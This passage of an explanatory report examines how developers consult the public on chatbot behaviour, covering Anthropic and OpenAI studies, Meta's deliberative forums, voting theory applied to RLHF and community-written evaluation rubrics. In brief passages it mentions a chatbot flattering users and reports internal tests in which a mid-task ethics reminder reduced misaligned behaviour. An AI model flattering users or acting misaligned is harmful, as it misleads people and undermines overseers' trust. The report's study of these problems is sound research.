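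The public's model was an experiment, and Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public's. But in its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic reported that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research. This is a traceable effect on a commercial model, though a small one, given that the public's constitution contained 95 ideas.

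*Alignment as Jurisprudence* cautions that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose would govern. This is only partly fair, since the score protects the smaller of the two groups by keeping any statement that either group firmly rejects from ranking high. But it doesn't protect smaller minorities within each group. If 50 of the 1,000 participants had shared an objection, it could easily have been outweighed by the votes of several hundred others in their group. Participants also couldn't say how much a rule mattered to them or which of two conflicting rules should take priority, so the organisers left such conflicts to the model.

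On the median statement, the share of people who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues were encouraged by this consensus and thought public participation might overcome partisan divides. The wording of the statements probably explains some of the consensus, since hardly anyone will vote against a statement that a chatbot should be kind and honest. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

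### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI asked people about specific model answers. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which had informed some changes to the Spec. In August, OpenAI followed with a larger effort to trace people's preferences through to the Spec's text.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, each with four responses written to cover different opinions about the best answer. They ranked the responses, gave their reasons, scored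 some ready-made criteria and could add their own.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, includes a request from a user who asks whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In another, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

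This does not mean that 80 per cent of people approve of the Model Spec. If the figure counts pairs of responses that the model and a participant put in the same order, random rankings would agree half of the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences, which likely influenced how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the text. Another model might have applied the same text differently and produced a different figure.

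On average, about 17 of the study's 1,000 participants judged each of the 986 requests that Hitzig and colleagues kept after cleaning the data. Even if those 17 had been a random sample of the world's population, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points. OpenAI could pool many requests on the same subject to help find broad patterns, but the study shows little about what the public wants in any single case.

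### From disagreements to new rules

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model analyzed the rankings and reasons, drafted changes, tested them on the ranking model, and selected those that brought that model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the human-led method, a researcher read the material and drafted changes, and a reasoning model then assessed whether the participants' reasons supported each change, contradicted it or were unrelated to it.

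The researcher picked up points that the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading everything by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows. The automated method can handle more participants, but it favours wording that works on one particular ranking model. The same wording might produce a different result with another model or a human reader.

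OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, which express an existing principle better, from changes of principle, and it was less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy. Reviewers weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks the data could not show.

One of the changes OpenAI adopted was a fairly modest clarification of its rule on political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that the topic, politician or party makes no difference.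 The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 contains this wording, and gives a speech in favour of an election candidate as an example of allowed content.

The October version also has an example in which the assistant argues that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. This example fits the gap over pseudoscience, although the study may not have prompted it.

OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both describe two other proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions but needed more research and better safeguards first. In the October version, the assistant is still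 not allowed to tailor political persuasion, and it may write erotica only in artistic, scientific and similar contexts. OpenAI says there that it is exploring how to allow more erotica.

In both cases participants wanted a more permissive model than OpenAI was willing to offer. OpenAI had good reason to be more cautious. Someone who ranks four replies to one request can't see what would happen if a political campaign sent a million such requests, and OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. But OpenAI chose that format. If preferences should only count once people have weighed the wider risks, it should have told participants about those risks, as the Gunning principles would require of a public authority. As it was, participants' answers on these two subjects had little chance of changing the decision.

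Participants in OpenAI's consultation never got to comment on the final proposals. OpenAI concedes that it may have misinterpreted what they meant, and that people may find a process with so many automated steps hard to follow and therefore not legitimate enough. The company's choice of requests shaped the feedback, and the English requirement skewed the sample. The analysis focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements with one another for future work.

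Even an adopted change may take time to reach users. In the 2023 experiment, the public's principles were used directly in training. By contrast, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec describes behaviour the company is working towards, usually up to three months ahead. OpenAI's released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and sometimes teaches the wrong thing. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes since 2024, but describes no role for outsiders in the approval.

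### Rubrics from the participants' criteria

In January 2026 OpenAI reused the same participants' answers. For each request, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and some had written and rated their own. About 15,000 criteria remained after cleaning, and Hitzig and colleagues turned them into rubrics, which are written lists for scoring a response.

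The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. For example, the criteria for a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal include both adding relevant Islamic context and leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. A shorter version has at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. This makes it easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

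In a test of the rubrics, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the requests. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297, from 31 countries, were new. The scores were a poor guide to individual preferences. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores were a fair guide to the combined ranking of everyone who had judged a request, with about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order.

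Hitzig and colleagues present the rubrics mainly as a way to compare models, and caution that a higher score is not always better. Critics can see what a response earned points for, which they can't do with a plain ranking. One parent in the dataset wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The short rubric rewards a response that encourages the parent to express unconditional love. Anyone who thinks a chatbot should not promote that as a norm can remove the criterion and check whether the models' ranking changes.

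### Anthropic's conversations on moral formation

A vote or a ranking can show that people want an honest chatbot, but it gives little guidance on how to keep it honest under pressure. Anthropic has taken this kind of question to people who study character. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes the company's several months of dialogue with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

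Anthropic sought out communities with a long tradition of thinking about virtue and the good life rather than sampling the public, and included people with a range of political beliefs. They discussed what it means for an AI to be good, which traits it should show, and how its character can resist bad habits such as flattering users. Anthropic calls this subject moral formation, and says it does not want to align Claude with any single tradition. It also used the meetings to explain how it expects advanced AI to affect society. This two-way exchange is closer to participation than to consultation by Rowe and Frewer's definitions, although Anthropic still makes all the decisions.

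The clearest result so far comes from an experiment that followed a session with scholars of neuroscience and character. The discussion kept returning to how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before actions with serious consequences, and often noted its own conflict of interest. With the tool built into how Claude makes decisions, Anthropic found markedly less misaligned behaviour in several internal tests. The company gave no figures, and does not yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from stopping to think.

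That idea came from a conversation between people who knew how character develops and people who knew how to test a model, and a survey probably wouldn't have produced it. In Fiorino's terms, this is the substantive reason for involving outsiders, since they contributed something the specialists lacked. The exercise is much weaker as a source of democratic legitimacy, because nobody elected the participants or chose them at random.

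The dialogues' effect on Claude's constitution is less clear, because Anthropic did not report any change to it as a result. The dialogues grew out of Anthropic's requests for feedback from people in different fields and traditions when it wrote the document. Anthropic hopes that they might now inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests for.

This leaves Anthropic open to a charge of ethics-washing, or making a show of moral concern to protect its reputation without changing what it does. Anthropic chose whom to invite, and religious leaders and philosophers lend a company more respectability than anonymous survey participants do. The reminder tool experiment is evidence against the charge, because Anthropic acted on something it had heard and tested whether it worked. The project was also too new to reasonably expect a rewritten constitution.

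The better criticism is that, in its announcement, Anthropic did not name the groups, list their recommendations or say which ones it had turned down. Partnership on AI's guidance calls for telling participants what an organisation will and will not adopt. Anthropic may have done so in private, but outsiders cannot check. For the 2023 experiment, Huang and colleagues published the anonymised statements and votes, so anyone can see which proposals were left out. If a passage on honesty in Claude's constitution changes next year, readers will need a similar record to tell whether a theologian or an engineer suggested the change.

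## Do people's answers show what they want, and how can they be combined?

The published votes from Anthropic's 2023 experiment record which statements each participant agreed with. They don't show whether the participant held that view before reading the statement, or still held it a week later. Even if every vote expressed a settled opinion, somebody would have to choose a rule for combining a thousand opinions into one list, and different rules produce different lists.

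### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review this research and apply it to AI in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often barely related. Researchers call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results can change dramatically when a questionnaire offers "don't know" as an option.

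Other people care about the subject but form their preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Their answers can then depend on the wording, which is known as a framing effect. For example, people choose differently when told that 90 per cent of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10 per cent die. The type of question matters too. Some people choose option A over option B, but rate B higher when they score the two separately.

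People may also understand a question differently. One rater might take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third offering practical steps. Their ratings of a chatbot can then differ because they interpret the word differently, even if they agree about the chatbot itself.

These problems affect a common form of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare responses, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If incidental wording influenced the raters' choices, the reward model learns that influence too.

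Consultations on chatbots are probably prone to these problems, since few people have ever had to decide how a chatbot should answer a sexist manager. People have firmer views on broader questions, but the numbers still vary between polls. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, each worded differently. Between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences between the pollsters may explain part of that range. A politician could safely conclude that most Americans are uneasy about the pace, but couldn't safely rely on any one percentage.

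### Do raters agree with themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, where people score chatbots' responses, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral response on whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four to confusion or carelessness, and one to a real but unsettled view.

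These cases are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. All 25 non-attitudes also concerned greetings, thanks or simple facts, which are not topics for consultation. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was a non-attitude. So the PRISM results give little support to the paper's claim that such failures are common in the value judgments that matter most for AI. A rater might also have had a reason to score a greeting lower after seeing a livelier one.

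The second dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of framing with three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. The largest gap came from one person who rated two requests for ways to increase a nuclear reactor's output while disabling its safety systems, giving the first version 100 and the second 0.

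The averages are more informative than this extreme case. For the reactor prompts, the average rating was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other. For a pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22 per cent of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3) because the individual inconsistencies cancelled out. A developer can deal with that kind of inconsistency by recruiting more raters, but this would not remove a 15-point shift caused by the wording.

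There are only three pairs, though, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The prompts in one pair ask different questions about Goldman Sachs executives and have little in common except that both are harmless. In the software pair, one version says that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps, so a careful rater might see a difference. The reactor pair is therefore the best evidence of framing in the dataset. A follow-up survey also found inconsistent ratings, but it had only 15 participants.

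Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict. For each rater, they compared the spread of ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random selections of that person's ratings. Raters with relatively wide spreads within themes gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

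This measure has a serious weakness because requests about privacy range from innocent to dangerous. A rater who carefully tells them apart will have a wide spread of ratings, while one who marks them all as harmful will look consistent. The 18.6 per cent figure shows that the verdicts depend heavily on which raters are included, but not that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing any raters would produce a better model.

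An unstable answer can still contain information. Someone who picks response A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. The easiest precaution is to repeat a few questions later in the session and to give some participants a different wording. If the answers change, the organiser at least knows not to treat them as instructions.

### Four ways of asking

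| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating or ranking outputs | Reactions to a specific response, including preferences people could not have described beforehand | The reasons, unless people can add them, and the effects of widespread use |
| Voting on principles | Which general rules many people endorse, and where groups divide | How people would apply a rule, or what they would give up for it |
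| Interviews | What people think a question means, and problems the organiser had not considered | How common a view is |
| Deliberation | What people think after hearing facts and objections | What people who did not take part think |

OpenAI's participants ranked outputs and Anthropic's voted on principles, so the two companies' results are hard to compare. A person might vote for a rule that chatbots should respect everyone's beliefs, then rank a blunt debunking of astrology first. Both answers may be accurate, since the vote shows what the person wants in general and the ranking shows how they apply that to one case.

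Interviews are the best way to find out whether people understand "helpful" differently. Consistency tests can't detect this, because someone who always takes the word to mean "informative" will pass them. In a cognitive interview, people explain how they understood a question and reached their answer. Doing a dozen of these interviews before a large survey would probably improve the survey more than adding a few hundred respondents.

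### Deliberation: Meta's Community Forums

Deliberation gives people time to form an opinion before they answer. Meta has tried it in its Community Forums. The first full forum, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, had more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries, according to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). Meta held a forum on generative AI in October 2023 to complement advice from experts and academics.

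The Meta Community Forum used Deliberative Polling, in which people answer a survey, receive balanced information, discuss the subject and answer the survey again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing proposals for how chatbots should behave. An advisory committee had checked the briefing materials, which listed arguments for and against each proposal. Participants met in small groups by video, and software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet members to talk. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts. A control group of 1,108 other people answered both surveys without deliberating.

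One of the largest shifts concerned whether chatbots should use someone's past conversations to improve the service without informing that person:

| Country | Participants | Opposed before | Opposed after | Change in average score, minus the control group's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 42.6% | 56.9% | −1.15 |
| Germany | 402 | 49.4% | 62.1% | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 414 | 36.2% | 47.2% | −0.49 |
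| United States | 393 | 35.7% | 51.8% | −0.60 |

The last column matters because opinions can change without deliberation. On this proposal, the American participants' average score (higher means more support) fell from 5.11 to 4.15, but the control group's score also fell, by more than a third of that amount. The news may have influenced both groups, or answering the first survey may have made people think.

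Some shifts were towards less protection. The share of American participants who wanted a chatbot to say in every response that it was a bot fell from 34 to 19 per cent, and more people preferred occasional reminders or a notice at registration. "Don't know" answers mostly became rarer. Among Germans asked whether chatbots meant for amusement should be unpredictable and edgy, they fell from 19 to 5 per cent. Many participants evidently had no firm view before the weekend.

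Deliberation changed fewer opinions than the before-and-after figures suggest. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 measures in each country. The difference was statistically significant on eleven measures in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two per country at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the American result is not much better than chance. Chang and colleagues reasonably add that it is also informative when an opinion stays the same after a weekend of counterarguments.

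The claim that the results apply to each country's general population is less convincing. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its panels, which people choose to join. A third were interested in the forum, and 39 per cent of those invited took part. About 60 per cent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, roughly the share of all Americans who had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. Weighting by age, sex and education cannot fully correct for participants' greater curiosity about AI.

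The organiser's choice of information can also influence what people conclude. After the weekend, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, including from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain. Participants may have changed their views because they understood the technology better, or because of the briefings and experts that a Meta project had selected. The advisory committee reduces this risk, but a second forum with independently written materials would be a better check.

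The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes another Meta forum, held in October 2024, on how AI agents should provide proactive, personalised services. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip. In November 2025 the lab ran a forum on agents with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants in the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to these uses if the agent protected privacy or asked for approval before acting. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings but names no product that changed because of them. The lab has announced another forum for 2026 with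 more companies.

Deliberation helps people form preferences, as well as revealing those they already had, under better conditions than a quick questionnaire. It can therefore show what an informed public might accept, but it is a poor way to predict how users will react, because almost no users will have considered the subject at such length.

### How Polis scores a statement

Combining people's answers requires a rule, even when the answers are well considered. Polis, the voting platform in Anthropic's experiment, starts by sorting participants into groups. It records their votes in a table, estimates missing votes, and places each person on a two-dimensional map near others who voted similarly. An algorithm then divides the map into clusters. The process uses only votes, so it doesn't require data on anyone's age or party.

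The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the scoring formula. Polis calculates (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2) for each group, then multiplies the results together. The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from counting too much. A group with no votes gets 1/2, and a group with three votes, all in agreement, gets 4/5 rather than 1.

Suppose there is a group of 700 people and a group of 300, and everyone votes on two statements:

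| Statement | Agree in group of 700 | Agree in group of 300 | Agree overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 630 (90%) | 60 (20%) | 69% | 0.18 |
| Y | 455 (65%) | 195 (65%) | 65% | 0.42 |

For X, the smoothed rates are 631/702 (about 0.90) and 61/302 (about 0.20), and their product is about 0.18. For Y, both rates are about 0.65, so their product is about 0.42. Each statement has majority support overall, but if only one can be chosen, counting everyone equally selects X and the Polis formula selects Y. The formula lets the group of 300 block a statement it dislikes, however popular the statement is in the larger group.

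The result depends on how the algorithm divides people into groups, as the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. If it had split the same 1,000 people into two groups with the same mix of opinions, X would have 69 per cent support in each and a score of 0.48. Y would still have 0.42, so X would win without anyone changing a vote. Group size makes almost no difference, so a cluster of 30 people could block a statement as effectively as one of 300. This helps vulnerable minorities, but it also helps well-organised lobbies.

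Other group-based rules can disagree with Polis. The platform Remesh usually works with groups named in advance, and it scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group instead of multiplying the groups' rates together as Polis does. If one statement has 95 and 60 per cent support in two groups and another has 70 and 65 per cent, the first ranks higher under Polis's rule and the second under Remesh's.

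All such rules are better at finding common ground than at settling disputes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes Polis as a way to show participants where they stand and where they agree. A developer can safely adopt statements that every group likes, but there may be none on abortion, and the developer still needs an answer for a user who asks about it.

### When majorities go round in a circle

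Rankings contain more information than votes for or against, but they can fail to produce a stable winner. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine. It can refuse, give general information or state an exact figure, and three people rank these options:

- Ana is cautious and prefers refusal, then general information, then the figure.
- Ben prefers general information, then the figure, then refusal.
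- Carla prefers the figure, then refusal, then general information, because she thinks a vague answer about medicine is the most dangerous kind.

Ana and Carla prefer refusal to general information. Ana and Ben prefer general information to the figure. Ben and Carla prefer the figure to refusal. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

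If a developer held two rounds of voting, whoever set the order of the votes could choose the result. If the first vote is between refusal and general information, refusal wins but then loses to the exact figure. If the first vote is between general information and the exact figure, general information wins but then loses to refusal.

### What voting theory says about training on human feedback

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences, applies to RLHF because a reward model gives each response a single score, even when raters disagree. The usual method assumes that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 73 per cent if A scores one point higher.

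Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the score each response can receive, the reward model ranks responses as a voting rule called the Borda count would, by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate matches its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by real win rate.

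This can go wrong when a new option is added. Suppose three of five raters prefer a direct response, A, to a cautious one, B, so A wins. The developer then adds C, a clumsier paraphrase of B. All five raters prefer B to C, and the two who preferred B to A also prefer C to A. A now beats a random alternative 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, an average of 70 per cent, so B gets the highest score even though A still beats each of the others by three votes to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise warns that Borda-like training can pass over an option that would win every direct contest.

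Language models constantly produce paraphrases, so the outcome may partly depend on how many versions of an answer happen to be in the data. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone must then define "close". *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also uses distances between responses, and notes that most work in this area still treats responses as unrelated options.

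Before training, developers often replace the raters' divided votes on each pair of responses with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this apparent data cleaning changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many direct contests they win. In the example, A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first again.

Real reward models also have to score responses they have never seen, so they can't set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can give the lower score to a response that every rater prefers. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

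Comparisons also don't show how much people care. If raters split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or each half may find the other's choice intolerable. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two can under certain assumptions. Asking each person a little more may therefore be more useful than asking more people.

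The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. One condition is that the choice between A and B should not depend on C, which the paraphrase example violates. These problems do not make RLHF impossible or illegitimate. Arrow's theorem also applies to elections, and people still hold them. When raters largely agree, for instance that a response with an invented court case is worse than an accurate one, most rules give the same result.

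Social choice theory shows that a developer can't take "human preferences" from the data without favouring some people over others. The Borda count favours compromises that few people strongly dislike, though critics object that these can be bland. Copeland's rule favours responses with majorities behind them, even narrow ones. The theory describes these effects precisely, but it doesn't establish which is fairer or who the raters should be. A developer should at least publish its rule and check whether another reasonable one would have changed the outcome.

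### One default or several?

A developer doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. One approach from social choice theory, the maximal lottery, picks responses at random with chosen probabilities. In the cycle above, each option would get one third, and no other mix would beat that on average. Halpern and colleagues describe a training method that aims for this kind of balance. The approach is mathematically elegant but seems a bad way to answer medical questions, since one patient could get a refusal and another an exact dose for the same question, purely by chance.

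Giving different groups different defaults is more promising. Suppose statement X describes a default setting, and everyone who rejects X wants the opposite. Applying X to everyone suits 690 of the 1,000 people. Giving the group of 300 the opposite setting suits 870 people, 630 in the larger group and 240 in the smaller one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a related compromise, a single model that would reflect groups' preferences in proportion to their share of the population.

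People seem willing to accept some variation. In the 2025 forums, participants in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones, and wanted the agent to ask about their preferences instead of inferring them from location or language. Asking is also more accurate, because a developer who relied on group membership would give the wrong setting to the 60 people in the group of 300 who agree with X.

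But participants in the 2023 forum also wanted limits. After deliberating, 70 per cent of German participants and 62 per cent of Americans thought chatbots should draw on perspectives from the user's national organisations, unless these conflicted with human rights or marginalised some groups. Only 30 per cent of Germans and 39 per cent of Americans supported using them regardless.

Separate defaults work best for matters that concern only the user, such as tone, humour or how much detail to give. They can't protect other people who are affected by how someone uses a chatbot. Women who apply for a job with the sexist manager in OpenAI's dataset gain nothing from choosing the settings on their own chatbots, so any rule that protects them has to apply to the manager's chatbot.

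## How can affected people help to evaluate a model?

A rule that protects the women who apply to the sexist manager is useful only if the chatbot follows it. To check whether it does, the developer has to decide what counts as helping someone discriminate, turn that into a test, and run the test on the chatbot's answers. The applicants could help most with deciding what counts, but developers usually ask outsiders to help only with running the test.

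Social scientists often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as job satisfaction, and they do it in three steps. They turn a vague concept into a precise definition (systematisation), build an instrument from that definition, such as a questionnaire, a rubric or a computer program (operationalisation), and then apply the instrument to particular cases and record the results. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same steps to AI. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot treats older users with respect must first decide whether calling an 80-year-old "dear" is disrespectful, then write yes-or-no questions for a scorer, and finally score a few thousand conversations.

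Outsiders typically take part in the third step, as raters. This suits developers, because rating is quick, needs little explanation and produces numbers. Developers also want tests they can repeat on every new model, so they increasingly replace human raters with a model judge, an AI model that scores another model's output. But a rater who objects to being called "dear" can do little if the definition ignores it. Johnson and colleagues argue that affected people can take part in the first step and leave the engineering to others.

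### Rubrics from the people depicted

Johnson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, tried this with AI-generated pictures. They asked members of three communities what makes a picture of an object "culturally appropriate". Ten participants were blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine came from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Researchers who belonged to each community helped to choose two objects for it:

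- a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille
- from Tamil Nadu, a Pallanguzhi board, for a game with shells or seeds, and a Mridangam, a drum
- from Kerala, a Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and a Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

The workshops took place online between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants considered 10 pictures of each assistive device or 16 of each Indian object, and said whether a company could show each picture to the public and why. Then they listed the features that mattered most. The blind participants came in pairs, nearly always with a sighted friend or relative, and the facilitator read out a description of each picture. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five so they could argue with one another.

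The researchers turned these discussions into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, and a picture had to meet all of them to pass. In all three communities, people cared whether the object would work and whether anyone could mistake it for something else. A guide cane must not have a crooked handle or look like a wooden walking stick, which is used mostly by sighted people. A Pallanguzhi board needs two or three rows of at least five pits, each big enough for several shells. One participant said that a Kasavu saree without the white cloth and gold border is "just a saree".

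For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, write rubrics for the same objects. Its saree rubric was close to the community's, but it allowed silk as well as cotton. Its notetaker rubric required a screen for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person, and described braille only as rows of raised dots. The community's rubric specified cells with two columns and three or four rows, because braille is unreadable in any other arrangement. GPT-4o also left out the black disc on each head of the Mridangam, which gives the drum its tone.

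The most revealing mistake in GPT-4o's rubric was requiring a red band on the guide cane. Workshop participants disagreed about red tape on canes, and the researchers learned that it often means the owner is deaf as well as blind. Accurate pictures of an ordinary white cane would therefore have failed.

Participants contributed preferences as well as facts. Notetakers come with either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and blind participants preferred pictures of the braille kind, which emphasise touch and support their campaigns for investment in accessible technology. Newer models may well make fewer factual mistakes, but even a model that knew everything about notetakers could not decide for blind people how they want to appear. The final rubric accepts either keyboard, however, so this preference did not affect the scores.

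The researchers also dropped any criterion that participants strongly disagreed about, and they acknowledge that this may favour the dominant view within a community. Participants were divided on a third of the pictures overall, and on 63 per cent of those showing Pallanguzhi boards.

When the researchers applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures by hand, they got the same verdict as the majority of participants for more than 80 per cent of the pictures. This figure overstates the rubrics' accuracy, because the criteria came from discussions of those same pictures. The rubrics were stricter than the participants for five of the six objects. Participants accepted half of the saree pictures, for instance, but only 31 per cent passed the rubric. A picture fails the whole rubric if it fails one criterion, while people can forgive a small mistake.

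### How well a model judge applied the rubrics

GPT-4o then used the community rubrics to judge 300 new pictures from five image generators. The researchers who had created the rubrics judged the same pictures by hand. The two sets of verdicts agreed for 78 to 88 per cent of the pictures, depending on the object. But most of the pictures were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would have done well too. The last column shows how well:

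| Object (50 pictures each) | Researcher's pass rate | GPT-4o's pass rate | Agreement | Agreement for a judge that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

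The guide cane was the only item on which GPT-4o did better than rejecting every picture would have. A developer who relied on it would have reported that one in six pictures of the Chundan Vallam was right, when none was. For Pallanguzhi, GPT-4o passed only 22 per cent of the pictures the researcher had passed. It could tell whether a cane was white (98 per cent agreement), but not whether braille cells were valid (39 per cent) or whether a boat's stern had the right shape (43 per cent). Many of the criteria it applied badly were very important to participants.

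Johnson and colleagues did not try to improve the judge, and current models are probably better at recognising shapes. Even so, a developer should report how often its judge passes bad outputs and how often it fails good ones, because one overall percentage can hide both errors.

People who had missed the workshops also found the rubrics hard to apply. A second researcher agreed with the first on only 64 per cent of the guide cane pictures, less often than GPT-4o did. The saree rubric forbids heavy embellishment, by which participants meant extra decoration on the body of the saree, not a patterned border. The second researcher took the rule to forbid all embellishment. The rubric's author remembered what participants had meant but had not written it in the rubric.

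The main difficulty in combining local knowledge with automated testing is writing criteria that a scorer who has never met the participants can understand. Developers need such criteria because they want a test they can run on every new model. The more precise the criteria, the more time researchers need with each community, and a global image generator depicts thousands of communities. This study needed 27 participants for six objects.

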